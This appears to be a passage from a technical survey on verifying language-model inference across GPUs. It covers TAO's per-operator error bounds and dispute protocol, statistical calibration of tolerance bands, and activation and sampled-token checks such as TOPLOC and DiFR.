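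In a language model's attention, *S* has a term for every earlier token, so the error bound normally grows with the length of the text. But attention often gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens. For such cases, Budzinskiy and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the effective number of tokens instead.

### Why the bounds stop at each operator

In principle, a verifier could carry the same calculation from one operator to the next and get a single band for the final answer. *LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser et al., 2026) derives the rule for two functions in a row, *f*(*g*(*x*)). The error in *g* reaches the output multiplied by the sensitivity of *f*, and *f* adds its own rounding error. The paper notes that worst-case bounds of this kind grow exponentially with the depth of the network. For example, if each of 36 layers could double an incoming error, an error of 10⁻⁶ entering the first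 layer would give a bound of nearly 70,000 at the end, which is wide enough to accept any answer.

In TAO's comparisons between GPUs, the actual differences stayed about the same size from the first operator to the last, apart from a few spikes. The worst-case bound is so much larger because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as possible.

TAO therefore calculates a bound for each operator separately, taking the operator's inputs as exact. Both parties have to agree on those inputs, so the verifier needs access to results inside the network as well as the answer. The prover can also deviate slightly at every operator, and the separate checks don't limit the combined effect of these deviations.

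### How TAO sets up a check

Yao, Su and colleagues first described the protocol in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (October 2025) and renamed it TAO in a March 2026 version of the paper. "Optimistic" means that a result stands unless someone disputes it in time, as with EigenAI.

The model's owner first publishes three digests, one each for the weights, the graph (the list of operators and how they connect) and the thresholds for each operator. Each digest is the root of a Merkle tree, which the owner builds by hashing each item, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. A short list of hashes can then prove that a particular tensor or operator belongs to the committed model.

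The prover runs the model on its own GPU and posts a digest that commits it to the model, the input, the output and details such as the GPU type, kernel versions and number formats. It also puts down a deposit. A coordinator holds the deposits and enforces the deadlines. In the prototype, the coordinator is a program on an Ethereum test network, but an ordinary trusted server could also serve.

TAO has two kinds of band for each operator. The first is a calculated bound. Yao and colleagues wrote formulas like the softmax one for 36 common operators, and they normally use the probabilistic form with λ = 4. The second band is measured. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared each operator's outputs, number by number, between every pair of GPUs.

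TAO records a profile of 23 percentiles, from the smallest difference through the median to the largest, for both absolute and relative differences. A threshold based only on the largest difference would let a prover shift every number by that amount. TAO takes the highest value of each percentile over all GPU pairs and inputs, then multiplies it by three as a safety margin. To pass, a result has to stay under the threshold at every percentile. If the threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the median and 10⁻⁴ at the maximum, a few numbers can be off by nearly 10⁻⁴, but at least half have to be within 3 × 10⁻⁶. Profiles also work when a longer prompt changes the size of the arrays, because they don't refer to particular positions.

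Yao and colleagues fixed the random seeds and turned on the software's deterministic settings, which added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. They used FP32 throughout and switched off TF32, a shorter format that tensor cores use for FP32 data. Different types of GPU still gave different results.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Anyone who can re-run the model can act as a verifier. If the verifier's output differs from the prover's by more than the measured thresholds, the verifier can open a dispute, which proceeds as follows:

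1. The prover cuts the graph into consecutive slices and posts digests of each slice's inputs and outputs, with proofs that the slices belong to the committed model.
2. The verifier re-runs the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the thresholds. By doing so, the verifier accepts the earlier slices and the inputs to the disputed one.
3. The prover cuts that slice into smaller ones, and the two repeat the process until one operator remains. Whoever misses a deadline loses the round.
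4. The verifier recomputes the last operator from the agreed inputs. If any number in the prover's output differs by more than the calculated bound, the verifier demands a proof that the output lies within it. A prover who can't supply one loses the deposit.
5. If the output is inside the calculated bound, a committee re-runs the operator and votes, using the tighter measured thresholds.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of operators. A graph of 4,096 operators takes 12 rounds if each round splits it into two slices, and four rounds with eight slices. In the tests, disputes with two slices took 11 to 13 rounds. Eight to twelve slices gave the best balance between time and proof size. During a dispute, the verifier did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once, in addition to the first re-run.

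The fourth step compares two FP32 results and allows them to differ by only one bound, although two honestly computed results could in theory differ by twice that. Even one number outside the band counts against the prover, however many numbers the operator produces. These shortcuts are probably harmless because real errors are far below the bound, but the bound's mathematical guarantee doesn't quite extend to the calculated check. The committee's vote is reliable only if most members are honest, which TAO assumes.

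Yao and colleagues also calculate how large the penalty has to be to deter a prover from running a cheaper model:

penalty > (honest cost − cheaper cost) / (*d* − ε₂).

Here *d* is the chance of catching a cheat, which equals the chance of a check times one minus the false-acceptance rate. The false-rejection rate is ε₂. Suppose an honest run costs $1, a smaller model costs $0.20 and verifiers check 5% of results. The penalty must then exceed $16 if the check is perfect, or $32 if the band accepts half of the cheats. No penalty is large enough if honest provers lose disputes as often as the check catches cheats.

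### Testing the bands against a dishonest prover

Yao and colleagues tested whether a prover could change a model's answer while staying inside each band. The simulated prover knew the input, the model, the thresholds and the dispute rules. It could alter results inside the network but not the weights or the graph, since the commitments would expose changes to those. An optimization program searched for alterations that would replace the model's top choice with a particular wrong one. For BERT-large (a text classifier) and ResNet-152 (an image classifier), this was a different label, and for Qwen3-8B it was a different next token.

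The tests used 250 inputs per model against the measured thresholds and 500 against the calculated bounds. Each input had five targets, one from each of five groups ranging from close runners-up to very unlikely answers, which gave 1,250 and 2,500 attempts per model. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the five groups.

| Band | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
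| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound (λ = 4) | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

Averaged over the groups, the worst-case bound let through 31% of attempts on BERT-large and 9% on Qwen3-8B. The probabilistic bound let through 1.5% on Qwen3-8B, and 0.5% when its width was halved. Under the measured thresholds, the attempts made hardly any progress, closing about 4% of the gap between the original answer and the target on Qwen3-8B.

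Yao and colleagues repeated the measured test with thresholds two and three times as wide, and the success rate stayed at zero. They use the same symbol for this multiplier and for the safety margin, so the widest setting is probably the one TAO would use in practice, not one three times looser. At that setting, the attempts on Qwen3-8B closed about 10% of the gap. With the measured thresholds, 1,000 honest runs produced no disputes at any of the three widths. The paper gives no false-rejection rates for the calculated bounds.

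### How a sound bound can be the weaker check

In mathematics, a bound is sound if it holds in every case its assumptions allow, so honest rounding never exceeds a sound worst-case bound. This is closer to what the proof systems of the previous section call completeness, because it ensures that an honest prover passes. Soundness in those systems means that a false claim can't pass, which a sound rounding bound doesn't guarantee.

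To keep this guarantee, the bound has to allow for every rounding error pointing in the same direction. This almost never happens on honest hardware, where positive and negative errors cancel. But a dishonest prover can choose deviations that all point in whichever direction changes the answer. The gap between typical and worst-case error, which only a dishonest prover would use, was large for the two language models. In Qwen3-8B, most measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the calculated bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². In ResNet-152 both were around 10⁻⁵, which may be why every attack on it failed.

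The measured thresholds are tighter because they cover only the behavior observed on four types of GPU, so they are not guaranteed to hold on a fifth. An honest prover with a new chip or kernel might exceed them. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose that the owner measure and approve new configurations before provers use them. Any approximation that changes the mathematics, such as quantization, needs its own committed specification.

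The calculated bound is still useful for rejecting results. As long as each operation is correctly rounded, rounding can't push an output outside this worst-case bound on any hardware. Yao and colleagues expect this check to catch a substituted model or undeclared quantization quickly, without a committee. An output inside the bound could still have been tampered with, so TAO checks it against the measured thresholds before accepting it.

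### What the 0% leaves open

Zero successes in 1,250 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.24% at 95% confidence, but these attempts weren't fully independent because five targets shared each input. A more serious limitation is that a better search method might succeed where this one failed. Ruling out every possible alteration would require bounding the combined effect of all the permitted deviations, which brings back the whole-network calculation that grows exponentially with depth.

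The tests also covered only one attack goal, producing a specific wrong label or next token, and one number format, FP32. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a different goal, making a model stop before it had answered, in BF16. TAO's comparisons accepted 4%, 52% and 0% of the tampered runs on three recent models, even though the simulated adversary didn't know the thresholds. On the first two models, the comparisons never identified the party responsible. Shi and colleagues wrote their own version of the comparisons and applied them at only two points in the network, so their result is stronger evidence against the thresholds in BF16 than against the full dispute procedure.

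The width of the band probably depends heavily on the number format. BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times FP32's, so honest runs differ more in BF16 and need a wider band. Jin and colleagues conclude that verifiers should treat FP32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. That rule would be expensive for providers, since most language models run in BF16.

Yao and colleagues tested one token at a time, so another open question is how a near tie affects the rest of a reply. They suggest that the parties agree on a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as always taking the first candidate in a fixed order when the scores are within a set margin. This would settle most near ties, though a pair of scores could still fall just inside the margin on one honest machine and just outside it on another.

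Jin and colleagues point out that a provider who tried this would have to search for a suitable alteration while the customer waits, though they regard this as a practical obstacle and not a guarantee against tampering. Yao and colleagues assume that the search would cost far more than the fee for the task, so a prover who wants to save money has no reason to try it. But a prover who wants a particular answer, for example from a model that approves payments, might be willing to spend more than the fee on a single reply.

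## Setting a band from measurements of honest runs

A band measured from honest runs is usually narrower than a calculated one, but its reliability depends on which runs the verifier measures. A verifier who leaves out a GPU type or a kind of prompt may later reject honest provers for using it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the specification. Anything it leaves open, such as the batch size or the attention library, adds to honest variation and widens the band. Fix the exact input tokens too, including any date in the prompt template.
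2. List the hardware and software that honest provers may use. This can be one reference deployment or, as Karvonen and colleagues allow, a pool of accepted GPU types and configurations.
3. Run representative inputs on every entry in the list, using machines the verifier trusts. These runs are the calibration set.
4. Choose a distance, and compute it between each run and the reference.
5. Set τ by a rule chosen in advance.
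6. Test τ on honest runs that played no part in setting it.
7. Freeze the settings, and recalibrate when the model, software or hardware changes.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, follow these steps for a form of training that adds noise to protect people's data. An untrusted GPU does the heavy computation, and a protected area of the CPU recomputes about a tenth of the training steps, chosen at random. Ge and colleagues calibrate on honest pilot runs with the same GPU and CPU, then freeze every setting before the training they want to certify. They recalibrate whenever the GPU family or the trusted software changes. After a change to the GPU's training software, they make new honest runs and recalibrate only if the differences fall outside the old range.

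The distance has to measure only rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compares two language models' activations in FP32 with their activations in BF16 on another type of GPU. At the end of the prompt, the median relative difference was about 1%. By the twentieth generated token, about 30% of the runs were processing a different token from their counterparts, so most of the difference in those runs came from the changed text. Feeding both runs the same tokens avoids this.

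### Three rules for τ

The simplest rule sets τ to the largest difference in the calibration set. Suppose that set contains *n* honest runs and a new honest run arrives. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest difference. The new run's difference therefore exceeds all the others, causing a false rejection, with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing a false-rejection rate of at most 0.1% this way requires 999 honest runs.

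By the same argument, if the verifier goes on to check *m* honest runs, the chance that at least one exceeds the old maximum is at most *m*/(*n* + *m*). After calibrating on 999 runs and checking 999 more, that chance can be as high as one half.

A second rule multiplies the maximum by a safety factor. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, which checks attention with random projections, doubles the largest clean difference, and *TAO* widens its operator profiles by a safety margin. A factor above one can only lower the false-rejection rate, by an amount that depends on how the differences are distributed. If one honest run in 1,000 exceeds a threshold and the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about one in 20 billion exceeds twice that threshold. If the differences instead have a heavy tail, in which differences twice as large are only four times as rare,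 one in 4,000 does.

Ge and colleagues found that the GPU and the trusted processor almost agreed on most training steps, but on rare steps the difference was about ten times larger. On those rare steps, one training example's gradient was typically very close to the size at which the method starts to shrink gradients, so a tiny rounding difference had a visible effect. A threshold set near the usual differences would stop honest runs on the rare steps, but one set near the larger differences would let a dishonest GPU deviate by that much on every step.

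The third rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, use it to decide when a small model's answer is good enough to keep. For a false-rejection rate of α, the rule sorts the *n* differences and sets τ to the one with rank

*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new exchangeable run then exceeds τ with probability at most α. If no two differences are equal, the probability is also at least α − 1/(*n* + 1), so the band is hardly wider than it has to be. For α = 0.1%, the rule gives:

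| Honest runs | Rank *k* | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | 999 | No finite threshold |
| 999 | 999 | Largest difference |
| 1,999 | 1,998 | Second largest |
| 9,999 | 9,990 | Tenth largest |

With 999 runs, the conformal rule and the maximum rule agree. With more runs, the maximum tends to keep rising as rarer cases turn up, while the conformal threshold stabilizes. Collecting more data should not make the check looser, so the conformal rule is the better choice for a large calibration set. The safety factor is most useful for conditions the calibration missed, which the other two rules don't cover.

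Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, set tolerances for testing GPU kernels by measuring the errors of correct kernels, taking the 95th percentile for each operation and number format, and multiplying it by 1.5. Developers often pick these tolerances by hand, and the hand-picked ones were up to 2,184 times as wide. With the measured tolerances, the tests caught 82.4% of the runs of faulty kernels, up from 73.2%, but they also flagged 20 of 1,882 correct runs (1.1%), where the old tolerances had flagged none. The 95th percentile alone would have flagged about 94, so the factor removed most of the false alarms. Sarkar did not choose the 1.1% rate in advance, and it comes from the same runs that set the tolerances, all on one GPU model.

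### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a verifier tests τ on *n* new honest runs and rejects none. If the true false-rejection rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* reports no false rejections in 1,000 clean trials of each check. At 95% confidence, this puts each check's false-rejection rate below about 0.3% on the GPU and prompts tested, which is a weaker result than the reported 0.0% might suggest. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 clean runs with no false rejections.

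The 1/(*n* + 1) false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far the rate for a single set can be from that average. Under the maximum rule, the true false-alarm rate exceeds *p* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 999 independent runs, 37% of calibration sets give a rate above 0.1%, and 5% give a rate above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that its own set keeps the rate at or below 0.1%, a verifier again needs 2,995 runs. If the verifier instead sets the band at the tenth-largest difference from 9,999 runs, 95% of sets keep the rate below 0.16%.

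*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls the average guarantee "marginal" and the stronger one "calibration-conditional". The stronger guarantee usually lowers detection power somewhat, because the verifier has to widen the band to guard against an unlucky calibration set.

Ge and colleagues aimed for a false-rejection rate of at most 0.1% per training run. For most model families, they checked this only on the runs they had used to set the thresholds, and they don't present those figures as estimates for new runs. They held back one run, with a new random seed, and calculated that the chance of rejecting it was below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That probability covers only the random choice of which steps to check in that run, so the result counts as just one success as evidence about other training runs.

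### Many checks at once

A false-rejection rate of 0.1% per check can lead to a much higher rate per run. Suppose a model has 40 layers and the verifier makes two checks in each. The chance that an honest run fails at least one of the 80 checks is at most 80 × 0.1% = 8%, and if the checks are independent, it is 7.7%.

Dou and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of checks. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, each of the 80 checks would need a rate of 0.00125%, and the maximum rule would need 79,999 honest runs.

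Combining the checks into one score requires far fewer honest runs. The verifier divides each difference by a typical size for that check, estimated from separate pilot runs, and keeps the largest of the 80 ratios. Each honest run gives a single number, so 999 runs are enough for an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%, whether or not the checks are independent. However, one noisy check can set the threshold for all of them.

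### Which runs count as evidence

All these calculations assume that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Prompt length, batch size and the type of text can all affect the differences. When Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs on seven matrix shapes, the A100 and H100 gave the same bits on three shapes and different bits on four. A verifier who calibrated only on the three matching shapes would set τ to zero and reject honest runs on the other four. Run length also matters if the verifier adds up differences over a run. Ge and colleagues do this, so their limits apply only to runs of the calibrated length.

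Repeating an input on one machine adds very little. Cankaya found that repeated runs differed by exactly zero when every setting stayed the same, so a thousand repeats give no more information than one run, and none about other types of GPU. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, point out that ordinary exchangeability can fail when data come in groups or as repeated measurements. Runs on the same GPU type form such a group.

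*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes separate methods for predicting another observation from a known group and for predicting one from a group nobody has seen. More runs on a known GPU type improve the estimate for that type, but the estimate for a new type depends on how many types have already been measured. If a verifier has measured four types and GPU types are exchangeable, the chance that a fifth would produce a larger maximum than the other four on the same inputs could be as high as 1/5, however many inputs the verifier used. Even that is optimistic, because a new generation of chips isn't a random draw from the old ones, so the verifier has to measure the new chips too.

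The conformal rule limits how often the verifier rejects honest provers, but not how often it accepts dishonest ones. Its guarantee covers only runs that could equally have been in the calibration set. A dishonest prover's runs don't meet that condition, since a prover who knows τ can choose a deviation just below it.

The verifier also has to control the calibration runs. Under the maximum rule, a dishonest participant can set the threshold for everyone by contributing one inflated run. The tenth-largest difference is more robust, because nine or fewer inflated runs can't raise it above the largest honest difference.

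### How widths vary between models

Chu and colleagues set the threshold in their system, MarginGate, by measuring how much batching changes a model's next-token scores. Like a tolerance band, the threshold is based on differences between honest runs, but MarginGate uses it to decide which tokens to recompute rather than whether to accept a run. For each of five models, they compared the scores from a batched run with those from a deterministic reference and recorded the largest change among the top 50 candidates. If no score moves by more than ε, the gap between two candidates can shrink by at most 2ε, so they started with twice the largest change. They then tried a series of thresholds and kept the smallest one that made every test answer match the reference.

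| Model | Largest change | Twice the largest | Threshold chosen | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 1.81 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 8.42 | 8.0 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.13 | 2.26 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.88 | 7.75 | 16.0 | 0.51 |

The largest change for Qwen2.5-7B is eight times that for Llama-3.2-1B and nearly four times that for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The median change is a poor guide to the largest change. Qwen2.5-14B and DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B have almost the same median, but the largest change for DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B is more than three times as large.

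For two models, doubling the maximum didn't make every answer match the reference. Llama-3.1-8B matched on 98.3% of answers with a threshold of 2.0 (the calculated value was 1.81), and DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B matched on 97.5% with a threshold of 8.0 (calculated value 7.75). The calibration must have missed some larger changes. For the DSR1 model, this may be partly because about 10% of the changed tokens involved a candidate outside the top 50, where Chu and colleagues hadn't measured.

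The chosen thresholds are also less certain than a 100% match suggests. The reported percentages are all consistent with 120 answers per model. Even with no failures in 120 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5%, and Chu and colleagues used these same trials to choose the thresholds. They kept the thresholds fixed on three other datasets, but for those they reported the time required, not the share of answers that matched.

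### How widths vary between number formats

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, study devices that answer questions from a local library of documents. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that lets the device find passages relevant to a question. The publisher ships the vectors with the text, and the device can recompute them as a check. The table gives the largest difference in any one number between honest computations:

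| What changed between the two runs | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| x86 or Arm processor, FP32, MiniLM | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nvidia GPU or x86 processor, MiniLM | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nvidia GPU or x86 processor, BGE-M3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size, FP16 on a GPU | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch, dynamic INT8 | Up to 0.03 |

Dynamic INT8 is an 8-bit format that chooses its scales from the whole batch while the model runs. One text in a batch can therefore change another's result, as in Karim's integer engine. The resulting differences are more than 100,000 times as large as those between processors in FP32, so a band wide enough for INT8 would be almost useless for an FP32 model.

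Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also calibrated a threshold for comparing INT8 vectors with FP32 ones. They encoded 1,745 texts and chose an angle of 25.3°, which about 0.1% of the honest vectors exceeded. The conformal rule would have chosen the largest angle, about 26.1°. But the texts ran in only 55 batches of up to 32, and texts in the same batch share their scales. If the batches are the independent units, the data can't support a false-rejection rate below 1/56, or 1.8%. They note that the threshold is specific to this batch configuration.

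### The guard width

Vector databases often store short codes instead of full numbers. An 8-bit code, for example, records which of 256 levels a number is nearest to. Honest runs on two computers normally produce the same code, but the codes can differ if the number is very close to the boundary between two levels.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore apply a tolerance only near the boundaries. Suppose the boundary is at 0.105, the guard width is 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the verifier computes 0.1050002. This value is within the guard width of the boundary, so either neighboring code passes. If the verifier had computed 0.1050009, only the matching code would pass. The verifier determines which entries are ambiguous without using the publisher's numbers.

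To calibrate the guard width, they tried a series of values and took the smallest one that accepted every honest vector. The results for 8-bit codes were:

| Model and platforms | Accepted with no guard | Guard width needed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, Nvidia GPU and x86 processor | 99.0% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MiniLM, Apple GPU and Arm processor | 99.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MiniLM, x86 and Raspberry Pi processors | 99.3–99.4% | 10⁻⁷ |
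| BGE-M3, Nvidia GPU and x86 processor | 91.3–91.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| BGE-M3, Apple GPU and Arm processor | 91.0% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The guard width carried over well between the desktop and the Apple laptop, but BGE-M3 needed a guard ten times as wide as MiniLM's. Coarser codes need a narrower guard. In a format that stores one code for each group of numbers, every BGE-M3 vector passed with no guard.

Choosing the smallest tested width that accepts every sample is the maximum rule, with the result rounded up to the next width tested. The BGE-M3 figures come from 5,000 documents, and the study's library has 950 passages. If new passages resembled the calibration documents, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the 950 could be as high as 950/5,950, or 16%. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe the widths as calibrations for their samples, not guarantees, and advise operators to measure their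 own platforms.

### A worked calibration for two GPU types

Suppose a provider may use GPU types A and B, and the verifier re-runs samples on a separate reference machine. The verifier wants to reject at most 0.1% of honest runs. The specification fixes the weights, software and input tokens, but leaves the batch size open because the provider won't disclose its traffic. All the measurements below are invented.

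The verifier collects 9,999 prompts for each type, with lengths and batch sizes like those in real use, and runs each prompt once. Both sides process the same tokens, and the distance is the relative error between their last-layer activations, in thousandths. If each type has its own band, the conformal rule sets the limit at that type's tenth-largest distance, which is 2.0 for A and 6.0 for B.

For a pooled band, the verifier combines all 19,998 differences and sets the threshold at rank ⌈0.999 × 19,999⌉ = 19,980, which is the nineteenth largest difference. B is noisier, so the nineteen largest differences all come from B, and the pooled threshold is 5.6.

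| | Separate bands | Pooled band |
|---|---|---|
| τ for type A | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| τ for type B | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Honest A runs rejected | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Honest B runs rejected | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| All honest runs rejected, half on B | 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| All honest runs rejected, 90% on B | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The pooled band meets the target only while type B handles at most about half of the runs. It is also much looser for type A, so a tampered run on A with a difference of 4.0 fails A's separate band but passes the pooled one.

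Before using the separate bands, the verifier tests them on 3,000 new honest runs of each type. If the true rejection rate is 0.1%, each type should have about three rejections, and eight or more would happen about 1% of the time. The verifier therefore decides beforehand to investigate if either type reaches eight. The verifier finds two rejections for A and four for B, so it keeps both thresholds.

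Separate bands work only if the verifier knows which GPU the prover used. Otherwise, a dishonest prover with type A can claim to have used type B and get the wider band. The verifier could test such claims by asking for a full record of some runs and repeating them on a type B machine, where the results normally wouldn't match exactly if the claim were false. If that isn't possible, the verifier should use 6.0 for both types. This lets a dishonest prover deviate slightly more than the pooled band of 5.6 would, but it keeps the false-rejection rate at 0.1% for honest provers with type B, whatever the mix of GPU types.

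## Checking activations and generated tokens

A provider that returns text can give a verifier three kinds of evidence to check against a calibrated band. It can send a fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply, generate the tokens from a random seed that the verifier also knows, or send the text alone. With text alone, the verifier can only test whether many replies look like the promised model's.

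| Evidence | What the provider has to disclose | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | A fingerprint with each reply | Whether the model chose the tokens |
| Tokens from a shared seed | The seed and the exact sampling rule | Changes too small to alter a token |
| Distribution of replies | Nothing beyond the text | Which of many plausible replies the provider picks |

For the first two, the verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model. This takes a single pass, and Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generating the same text. The verifier needs the weights, so customers can check only open-weight models, though a developer can use the same checks on its own servers.

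### TOPLOC's 128 largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fingerprint made from the largest activations in the last layer. Rounding affects small activations most, because they are often what remains after two large numbers nearly cancel. In a test of 2,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of the 128 largest activations at the 2,048th token had the same exponent (the power of two that sets a number's size) in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 activations.

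The check, which dates from January 2025, works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations and encodes their positions and values.
2. The verifier runs the whole text through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations at the same tokens.
3. The verifier decodes the provider's value at each of those positions and compares it with its own.

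The provider encodes the largest activations as a polynomial that passes through the position and value of each one. With only two activations, say 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, the polynomial is the line *y* = 2*x* + 3, and the provider sends just the coefficients 2 and 3. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 1 and 3 gets back 5 and 9. If the verifier's largest activations are at positions 1 and 4, the formula gives 11 at position 4, which is unrelated to the activation there and will probably count as a mismatch. The real scheme does this arithmetic on integers modulo a chosen number, so the encoding adds no rounding. It uses 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte modulus, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262,000 for the full activations.

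A BF16 number consists of a sign, an exponent and a seven-bit mantissa, which places the number between one power of two and the next. TOPLOC counts the exponents that differ. Where the exponents agree, it takes the differences between the mantissas and computes their mean and median. The run fails if any of the three results exceeds its limit:

| Statistic | Limit for BF16 | Worst honest run |
|---|---|---|
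| Exponents that differ, out of 128 | 38 | 28 |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 | 6.3 |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 | 4 |

The honest runs covered two types of GPU, setups with one or two GPUs, and three attention libraries. Replies from a different model had at least 125 differing exponents. Hidden instructions in the prompt caused at least 67 differing exponents, even when the instruction was just a short one to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the limits from these same error tables, so the figure is weak evidence of the false-rejection rate on new hardware.

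The limits are also generous. A run passes with 38 exponents wrong and the other mantissas off by an average of ten steps, or about 4 to 8% of each number's value. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit inference differs only slightly from BF16, and that a verifier may need the provider's exact hardware and attention library to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues found that they could not detect quantization with a single set of limits for all models. When they fitted a separate threshold for each model, they detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens, using fingerprints of at most 32 of the largest activations, so the weakness seems to lie in the fixed limits rather than the activations.

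Like other activation checks, TOPLOC doesn't show that the advertised model wrote the text. Ong and colleagues note that a provider could write the reply with a cheap model and use the advertised one only for the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that producing a valid fingerprint costs as much as honest inference, so the provider would have no reason to do this. But they also estimate that a single pass over finished text costs several times less than generating it, so the provider could still save money.

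Prime Intellect, where most of TOPLOC's developers work, has used the method on a large scale. It trained a reasoning model on examples from other people's GPUs and used TOPLOC to validate all of those machines. The validators check a random selection of batches, reward valid ones and penalize invalid ones (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). They also run separate checks on the sampling and the data.

### Random projections

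Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, draws on every activation instead of the largest ones. The two parties use a shared seed to generate a random matrix *P* with *k* rows, where *k* is far smaller than the number of activations *D*. The provider sends *Pa*, which is only *k* numbers, and the verifier computes

*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖,

where *a* and *â* are the provider's and the verifier's activations. A random projection shrinks the distance between two arrays by a factor of about √(*k*/*D*), whichever arrays they are. With 4,096 activations and *k* = 8, every distance shrinks to about 4% of its size, so a tampered run that was ten times as far away as an honest one usually still stands out.

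Activation-DiFR takes 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. One test was to detect an 8-bit (FP8) KV cache, the store of intermediate results that lets a server avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC 0.6. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC 32, because the verifier had to distinguish the effect of the FP8 cache from differences between the GPUs.

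### Tokens from a shared seed

Token-DiFR needs no fingerprint because it compares the tokens themselves. Two honest runs of a model normally produce different text because sampling is random. But the random numbers come from a seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them.

Most serving software, including vLLM, chooses tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

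*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is) and *g*ᵢ is the noise. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model assigns it. The verifier computes the same totals from its own scores and the shared noise. It measures disagreement by the margin, which is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider claims.

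Suppose *T* is 1 and the model is choosing among three words:

| Token | Verifier's score | Shared noise | Total | Margin if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| coffee | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| juice | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The verifier expects "tea". An honest provider could have produced "coffee" if rounding had closed the 0.1 gap between the two words' scores. Rounding would hardly ever close the 2.2 gap between "tea" and "juice", so "juice" suggests a different model, seed or setting. With another seed, any of the three words could have been the expected one.

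Sampling rules usually also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-*k* keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores, and top-*p* keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. If the provider claims a token that the verifier's filters exclude, the margin is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap all margins so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

The provider has to accept a seed with each request and disclose its sampling code, which is typically a few dozen lines. Karvonen and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their paper that if the provider also logs the seeds, a verifier can check any past request. At temperature zero, the server adds no noise and always picks the highest-scoring token, so a customer can run the check without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only when a request specifies temperature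 zero. The method is also untested on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. To check speculative decoding, the verifier would need a record of how the server arrived at each token.

### How well the two checks worked

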